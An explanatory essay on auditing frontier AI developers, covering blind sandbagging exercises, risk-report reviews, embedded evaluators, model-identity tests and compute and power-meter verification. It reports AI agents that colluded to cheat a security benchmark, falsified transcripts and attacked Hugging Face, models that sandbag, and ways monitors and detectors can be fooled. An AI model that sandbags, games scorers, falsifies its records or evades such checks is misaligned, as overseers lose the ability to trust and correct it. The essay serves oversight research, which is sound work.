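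The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would in a dilemma, and it scored other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. Some individuals had a larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

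Shifts of this size would not change the conclusions of most audits, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful. But they point out that many alignment tests use invented people and companies, so these tests could miss behaviour that depends on a real and important user. An auditor who logs in under a well-known name could instead see behaviour that other users would not. Repeating a test under many names would help, but it is hard to know which names matter. In the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, had the largest effect, and Askell's ranked 45th.

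In a comparison of 24 models, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Newer models referred less often to who the user was in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The researchers could read only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, so that model may have mentioned the user more often than they could tell.

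Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. He is right about prevention, but Chiodo's samples would still help check whether a model that did well in tests behaves as well in ordinary use.

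### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour and its written reasoning can both mislead, an auditor might look at its internal computations. The study of these computations is called *interpretability*. A common tool is the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in the model's activations, such as one that tends to appear when the model is being deceptive.

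Apollo Research argues that safety training may keep a model from expressing a misaligned aim without removing the aim's internal representation, and that activations are harder to hide through training than words are. Some experiments support this. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to being tested, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In other work, Anthropic translated a model's activations into readable text and found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned any.

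Nobody knows how many of those signs were real. A translated activation is itself a model's output, and researchers have no record of what the original activation represented to check it against. To find out how far they can trust such tools, researchers need to test them on models whose flaws are already known.

### Blind auditing exercises

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask a team that knows nothing about the flaw to investigate. Anthropic's 2025 study of a model with a hidden objective was an early exercise of this kind, but it did not include harmless models built to provoke false alarms. Without these, a team can get a perfect score by reporting a flaw in every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models to the exercise.

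In a study by Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious. The red team could demonstrate the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, so there was a definite right answer about which two they were. A blue team of similar size received all five models, including their weights, and a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

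In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, used AI agents to compare them, tried different prompts and ran probes for deception, but it was not allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger. It wrongly accused all three harmless models and cleared the other sandbagger, Cedar, which it described as "the only model that should be deployed".

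For the second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and Cedar's scores rose so sharply that the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one of the harmless models. But it no longer flagged the sandbagger it had caught earlier, so it finished with two correct out of five. Later analysis suggested that the same training method would have exposed that sandbagger too, if the team had had time to try it on the right test.

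The blue team did poorly in the first phase even with white-box access. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms on harmless models, and the team could not tell which readings to believe. It would have done somewhat better if it had trusted the probes more. Auditors who include interpretability methods in an audit plan therefore need to explain how they will know when those methods are wrong.

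The training method worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. It brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training as a precaution before they measure a model's abilities. This would help in tests for misuse, where the auditor mainly needs to know what the model can do, but it would not show whether the model had been trying to deceive anyone.

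### What a clean audit is worth

The value of a clean audit depends on how often the audit detects a flaw when there is one. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden flaw, and that an audit detects 75% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the audit would clear 25 of the 100 flawed ones and 855 of the 900 sound ones. About 2.8% of the cleared models (25 of 880) would therefore be flawed, compared with 10% of all models.

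In general, if *p* is the probability of a flaw before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a flaw after a clean audit as

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The table applies the same method to other detection rates, keeping *p* at 10% and *f* at 5%.

| Detection rate | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit | Probability of a flaw after an alarm |
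|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 63% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 25% | 8.1% | 36% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

If an audit detects 75% of flawed models, a clean result lowers the estimated risk that a model is flawed by more than two-thirds. If it detects 25%, a clean result lowers that risk by only about a fifth, although the audit report could look the same. If it detects only 5%, the audit flags flawed and sound models equally often, so its result provides no information about whether a model is flawed.

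The starting probability matters too. Someone who thinks a flaw is 50% likely would still put the probability at 21% after an audit that catches such flaws 75% of the time finds nothing. No one has a good way to settle whether 10% or 50% is the better starting point, so reasonable people can disagree about whether to release the model after the same clean audit.

Existing blind exercises are far too small to provide a reliable detection rate. The blue team ended up catching one of two sandbaggers and accusing two of the three harmless models. The first result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. If those fractions were the true rates, a clean verdict would raise the probability of a flaw from 10% to 14%, because the team would clear flawed models more often than sound ones. Taylor and colleagues sensibly refuse to estimate detection rates from a single blue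 team and ten models, including those from a practice round.

A larger exercise would give a better estimate of how often auditors detect planted flaws, but not necessarily natural ones. To measure the detection rate for natural flaws, researchers would need a set of models known to have them, including flaws that every audit missed, but the set can't include flaws that nobody has found. Counting the natural flaws that auditors have caught, such as Astra's simulated attacks, doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many they missed.

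Planted flaws might be harder or easier to find than natural ones. The red team directly trained its models to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed the habit by itself might reveal this in its chain of thought. But a model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own aims might resist the training that exposed Cedar. Both planted sandbaggers came from the same original model, and their tests had clear right answers, unlike much of the work that frontier agents do.

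Developers also fix the flaws that their tests reveal, so the flaws that remain tend to be ones those tests miss. The same tests could therefore detect a smaller share of the flaws in a released model than in the same model early in its training, even if the auditors had become no less skilled.

Auditors could test how well they detect misalignment before an engagement begins. Someone outside the audit team could mix models with planted flaws among harmless ones, and the team could examine them with the same tools and hours it will have for the real audit. The audit report could then include the results of this test, including false alarms. Readers would still have to judge how similar the planted flaws are to the ones that matter, but if the team missed most of them, readers would have good reason to discount a clean result from the real audit.

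## Inspecting the company: embedded evaluators, risk reports and incident investigations

Some safety claims are about the company rather than the model, so testing the model is not enough to check them. For example, if a developer claims it would notice its own agents misbehaving, nobody can check this just by prompting the agents.

Outsiders have therefore begun to examine the companies themselves, by reviewing their risk reports, investigating incidents, or working inside them for weeks or months. METR, a nonprofit, has done much of this work, so most of the evidence about its effectiveness comes from one organization's experience.

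### Reviewing a risk report

A *risk report* is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. A reviewer reads it, asks for the evidence behind it and judges whether that evidence supports the conclusion, as a referee does with a scientific paper. Such a review is fairly quick and cheap, but the company chooses the argument that the reviewer assesses.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report as practice for possible future obligations, along with reviews by its own staff and by METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR drafts both with and without redactions.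 A reviewer who has both can tell readers whether the redactions matter.

Anthropic also claimed that its conclusion would hold for future models within a stated scope. METR could not examine models that did not exist yet, so for this claim it could judge only whether the limits of that scope were sensible.

The text under review can change too. METR reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revision it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision, and promised a new review if any difference affected its opinion. METR found most of the evidence in the March version clearly presented but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

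METR was much less satisfied in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research. The concern is that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

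For this review, METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Much of Anthropic's evidence was unpublished, including its internal tests of AI research ability, so an ordinary reader could not have done the same review. But METR judged only the argument. It did not show that research at Anthropic was speeding up dramatically, and finding out whether it was would require collecting evidence that the report lacked.

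METR had already tried writing the risk assessment itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR used this access to assess misalignment in the agents the companies used internally. With this approach, the outside evaluator makes the argument, but the company still decides what to share.

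Reviews also tend to arrive late. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not done so. METR's own list of publications shows a review of the section on misalignment on 20 October and one of the section on automated research on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

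### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

An incident investigation starts from an event rather than from an argument the company wrote. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's account as 37 pages and the other as 91.

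OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains why the safeguards failed and what the company would change, and attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. It reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

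The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed other agents through Artifactory, a shared store from which they all installed software. They began leaving each other messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 joined the attack.

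Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal an answer key.

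The agents' motive affects what needs fixing. Agents that expect a check on their methods and try to falsify the evidence could do so again whenever they face a task they cannot complete honestly. Better protection for the answers might have been enough if the agents had been after the answers.

OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credits the outside report by METR and Redwood with new details about how the agents used the board. METR and Redwood also printed passages of the agents' reasoning, including some where agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI's report contains almost no such passages, so readers have to accept the company's description of what its models were thinking. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises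 the lack of these passages.

Some of the evidence was unreliable. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained at least one such substitution. All the cases the investigators saw were small in scale, but they could count only the ones they detected. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

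Some of their figures come from small samples. For example, nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 49%. This is enough to show that the coordinator mattered, but not how much of the operation it directed.

OpenAI also limited the scope by setting the dates and excluding earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned remedies. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore depends on OpenAI and the advisers it engaged, such as the security firm CrowdStrike, to explain why the safeguards failed.

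In July, METR had set out what such an investigation should answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. By that standard, the August investigation gave a good account of what the agents did but only partly explained why they did it.

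A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blames OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. In OpenAI's defence, it invited the investigators back twice after they asked how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, and it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Starting with a narrow investigation also gets basic facts out sooner, in this case about six weeks after the attack, but a broader investigation should follow.

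### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can investigate an incident only if someone notices it and the company lets them in. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which developers would accept *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

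An embedded evaluator can find things out without knowing in advance which document to ask for. In a review, METR can send a list of questions and get answers to them. Someone who works in the building for months can see that a test keeps failing, ask the engineer who ran it, and learn that the team has stopped using the test.

METR had tried embedding evaluators for short periods before Amodei made his proposal. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for agents. He or she found several vulnerabilities that the company did not know about, so a reviewer could not have found them in a risk report.

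Employees generally cannot publish their employer's secrets, so an embedded evaluator needs some rights that employees lack. In its investigation at OpenAI, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR began its report by stating whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether the report is missing central evidence or only a few trade secrets.

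Companies also take a risk when they embed outside evaluators, because an organisation whose staff have worked inside several developers is an obvious target for anyone who wants those developers' secrets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

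### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence of what long access can achieve comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators, but called it "a good illustration" of why they are useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

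Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. If the index rises steadily over time, its slope gives the rate of progress, and a steepening slope means that progress is accelerating. METR estimated that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

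Anthropic supplied both the scores and the index. An interval that begins at 1.5 is good evidence that the slope increased, but the index may not measure the right thing. It favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better. METR sensibly gave a wider range for the true acceleration, saying it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3.

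METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help.) METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

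Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, estimating that the newest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had given them with little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. This was consistent with METR's criticism of Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey that pointed to a more reassuring conclusion.

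Anthropic's own recent estimates were closer to METR's. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR attributed its higher figure to the unreleased models, which it could include because it had access to their scores. But both of Anthropic's figures fall within METR's interval, so the extra data made little difference to the estimate. Long access was more valuable for investigating the causes, which nobody could have done from public test scores alone.

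It also changed some expectations. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace.

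METR's finding that progress has doubled does not directly contradict this. METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, while the August claim compared it with what the company would achieve today without AI. To get from one to the other, one has to know how much of the increase AI caused. Let *R* be the current rate as a multiple of the earlier one, and *s* the share of the increase due to AI. Without AI the rate would be 1 + (1 − *s*)(*R* − 1), so AI multiplies progress by

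*R* / [1 + (1 − *s*)(*R* − 1)].

With METR's central figures, *R* = 2 and *s* = 0.8, AI's multiplier is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The table gives the multiplier for other values of *R* and *s*.

| Current rate relative to the earlier rate | AI caused 50% of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

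These figures are probably a little low, because they are calculated as if AI had not sped up Anthropic's research at all before October 2025. Even so, METR's central estimates put the company close to its threshold, but not clearly on either side. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on a project that was not her own, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the report and the policy. Someone who prefers a lower value for either number could reasonably disagree.

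Anthropic's August claim covered the period up to mid-July, while METR's estimate is for October, so the company could have been below the threshold in July and above it three months later. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This criticism is about what Anthropic told the public at the time, so later progress does not answer it.

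McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy. A useful analysis would state which comparison the threshold uses and what evidence would show that the company had crossed it. Otherwise, Anthropic and its reviewers could agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether the stricter rules apply.

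### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Under their agreement, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR could still disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. In its report, reprinted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

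Readers can see the estimate of 1.9 and its interval and compare it with the company's system cards, but they cannot do the same for the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because most of the reasoning behind it is missing. Yet that estimate is crucial for deciding whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so another expert might have weighed it differently.

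McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a good reason to withhold research methods. It is a less convincing reason to withhold finer estimates of how fast Anthropic is moving, which KSL reports the redactions also limited, because competitors would learn much less from those estimates than from the methods.

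Anthropic's commercial interests were also mixed. It was preparing to go public later in November, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. But crossing the threshold would bring expensive obligations, and publishing the causes would help rivals. An outside reader can't tell from the gaps in a report whether they reflect these motives or the safety argument.

METR's other investigations had fewer gaps. In the four-company exercise in the spring, it stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. It made a similar statement about the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI let it publish 30 of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in its private report. METR paraphrased some of the others. Redaction was most damaging where the subject was closest to the company's most valuable research.

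METR partly made up for the gaps with a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A developer could go further by letting a second team read the unredacted report and publish a short statement on whether it agrees. Brundage and colleagues call for separately chosen teams only at their highest assurance level, but a second reading would cost far less than a second investigation and would reveal no more to the public.

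### Staying independent on the inside

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may start to think like its employees. They eat lunch with the researchers they are assessing, learn the company's vocabulary, and hear good explanations for things that look odd. They also need the company to cooperate again next year. This capture can happen even if evaluators accept no payment from the company, as METR's policy requires.

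METR disclosed one form of this pressure in its report on the Hugging Face attack. It wrote that it knew harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating the redactions. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. Readers cannot tell what the report would have contained without this concern, but most would not have known to ask if METR had not disclosed it.

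METR's record is also some evidence against capture. In May it rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, and in November it found that the company had understated its acceleration. In between, it spent most of 11 weeks with Anthropic's staff and data. An organisation that had adopted the company's point of view would probably have been less critical, at least about the August report.

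The November investigation shows how much insiders depend on other insiders to interpret what they see. METR found no serious bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A shorter visit might have ended while METR still held one of its earlier views. A longer stay can therefore correct mistakes, though it also gives the company more time to win the evaluators over.

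It would help if the evaluators took turns on site and colleagues who had never worked there challenged the draft, although newcomers would need time to learn how the company works. Reporting disagreement would also help and takes almost no effort. METR did this in November, when it attributed its main estimate to most of the staff on the project rather than all of them.

### More activity than people can read

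Even a completely independent evaluator with an employee's access can see only a tiny part of what a developer's AI systems do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents that month. Its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000. A separate system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

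A small embedded team could read all 50 cases that Anthropic's monitors found, but it would also want to know what the monitors had missed. Reading unflagged transcripts at random is a poor way to find out, because misconduct as rare as the break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests would seldom turn up.

Evaluators can have AI models do the reading, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack, but then they need to know how often those models make mistakes. It would be more efficient to test the monitoring itself. A small team can stage misconduct, vary how well it is hidden, and count how often the monitors catch it. METR's employee did something close to this at Anthropic in March, as did METR and Redwood at OpenAI in the autumn. They found new vulnerabilities on each visit, which lasted three weeks.

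Like blind auditing exercises, such tests can miss kinds of misbehaviour that the team did not think to stage. They also depend on the records being genuine, and the agents in the ExploitGym runs had already learned to falsify theirs. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security. An embedded evaluator could reasonably start with those tools, since every later check of the agents' behaviour depends on them.

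## Checking for undisclosed models and training

An audit of one model is of little use if customers receive a different one, or if the company is training another in secret. Even evaluators who work inside a company learn about such models only if someone mentions them or they appear in the records. An auditor therefore has to check that the company is serving the audited model and has declared all significant work done on its chips.

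### Matching the served model to the audited one

A developer may swap models for harmless reasons, such as sending some requests to a smaller model when the service is busy, or using a *quantised* version, which stores the weights less precisely and so costs less to run. But Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such changes can affect a model's safety. If the auditor tested refusals only on the original model, the quantised version that customers use may refuse harmful requests less reliably than the audit report suggests.

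An identity test looks for a swap in the answers themselves. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs nothing from the provider except text. The auditor sends 200 requests, then uses a separate copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising it finds each answer. Let *s* be the surprise at one token (the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gave it), *H* the surprise the model would expect there on average, and *σ*² the variance. Adding these up over all the tokens in an answer gives its score:

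*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²).

Answers from the claimed model should score around zero. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, but these tend to shift all the scores together. The test therefore removes the shared shift before counting the answers that score above 3.

The test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the claimed model's previous release, running on the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. It never detected that substitute when it wrote 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote 25%. This is worrying for auditors because a developer that secretly swaps models is quite likely to use an older version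 of its own.

The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights. Anyone can download the models in this study, but for a closed frontier model the auditor would have to make the comparison on the developer's computers.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test and, as Cai and colleagues describe, send familiar benchmark questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) counters this by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Quantised models are harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text by quantised models from text by the originals, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

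A stricter check controls for the randomness in how models choose their words. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the auditor share the random seed, so the auditor can re-run a sample of requests and know almost exactly what an honest provider should have returned. The match is not perfect because computers round and order their sums slightly differently from run to run. In one experiment, researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different outputs.

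These tests work reasonably well on open models today. None of them can reveal a model that the company uses only internally.

### Signed logs, attestation and proof of training

To check for undisclosed internal models, the auditor needs records from the machines. These can be kept in a signed log, where each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The technology is ordinary, but no developer is known to use it across its whole infrastructure, as Brundage and colleagues want for AAL-4. A signed log proves that nobody changed the record afterwards, but it can also preserve false entries, such as those in the transcripts that the Hugging Face attackers falsified.

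*Hardware attestation* means that a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. The chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When it loads software, it calculates a code from that software and signs the code with the key. The auditor checks that the code matches the one for the audited version. The auditor then has to trust the chip instead of the company. A manufacturer under pressure from its government could build chips that sign false records, so Brundage and colleagues suggest taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

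Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think such features could eventually have a smaller margin of error than any other method. They also warn of severe security problems and of having to replace chips that are not secure enough. Some Nvidia chips can already report limited facts about their software. For older chips, the verifier could record network traffic instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this, but someone would still have to analyse the raw evidence this produces.

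*Proof of training* connects a model's weights to a particular training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code it used in between. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks whether the result matches. If 5% of the intervals were false, repeating 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The American think tank IFP compares such spot checks to tax audits, which deter cheating without examining every receipt. But a developer might design data and code to fool a partial re-run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. And a genuine proof for one model does not show that the company trained no others.

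Cryptography could in principle make re-running unnecessary. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs of this kind to models with up to 70 billion parameters. IFP considers zero-knowledge proofs too costly for frontier work. *Seal, Then Sample* cautions that a proof of a standardised replay is not evidence that the original run took place.

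### Compute accounting

An auditor uses compute accounting to look for work that is missing from the records. The auditor estimates how many operations the company's chips could have performed, subtracts the work the company declared, and asks about the difference.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the company achieves 40% of that in practice. In 30 days, the chips perform

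100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10^26 operations,

which is the threshold in several US state laws. If the company hid 5% of its chips, those 5,000 would perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second and need about 580 days to reach 10^26. An auditor who could account for the other 95% could therefore rule out a hidden run of that size within the past year.

This offers limited reassurance, because a dangerous hidden run can be much smaller. A developer that already has a frontier model can train it further with a small fraction of the original compute, for instance to improve its hacking ability or remove its refusals. The table shows how long hidden chips would need for runs of different sizes.

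| Operations in the hidden run | Time on 5,000 hidden chips | Time on 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 580 days | 2,900 days |
| 10^25 | 58 days | 290 days |
| 10^24 | 6 days | 29 days |
| 10^23 | 14 hours | 3 days |

If further training took 1% of the original compute, the company could finish it on the 5,000 chips in less than a week. Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training gets more efficient. IFP estimates that efficiency may be improving at least tenfold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched next year with 10^25, and the hidden chips would need 58 days instead of 580.

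The 40% figure is also hard to check. If the chips really achieved 42%, a company that reported 40% would have as much undeclared compute as if it had hidden 5,000 chips. Auditors would have to know the true rate to within about two percentage points to notice the difference. Baker and colleagues list estimating the expected rate as an open research problem.

### Power meters

A verifier could check the company's declarations with power meters that the company does not control. In a large training run, the chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so the data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. Running models for customers does not produce this regular pattern.

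In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this signal and searched for it in five-minute recordings. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator could disguise the rhythm by greatly varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs.

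In small-scale experiments, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If large runs needed the same extra compute, the 58-day run in the table would take between 112 and 212 days. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can set off false alarms.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related method on one real chip running a small model. He clamped a sensor to the chip's power supply and fitted a detector to recordings of the declared work to flag anything else. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training he hid among ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

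The detector's weak point is the recording of declared work used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold from 340 five-second windows. When he added 18 windows of training to the recording, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no alarm on declared work. An operator could therefore hide that form of training by secretly running training for 90 seconds during calibration. Testing the detector with ordinary training would not reveal the problem, because the detector still caught ordinary training.

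### Chips that nobody declared

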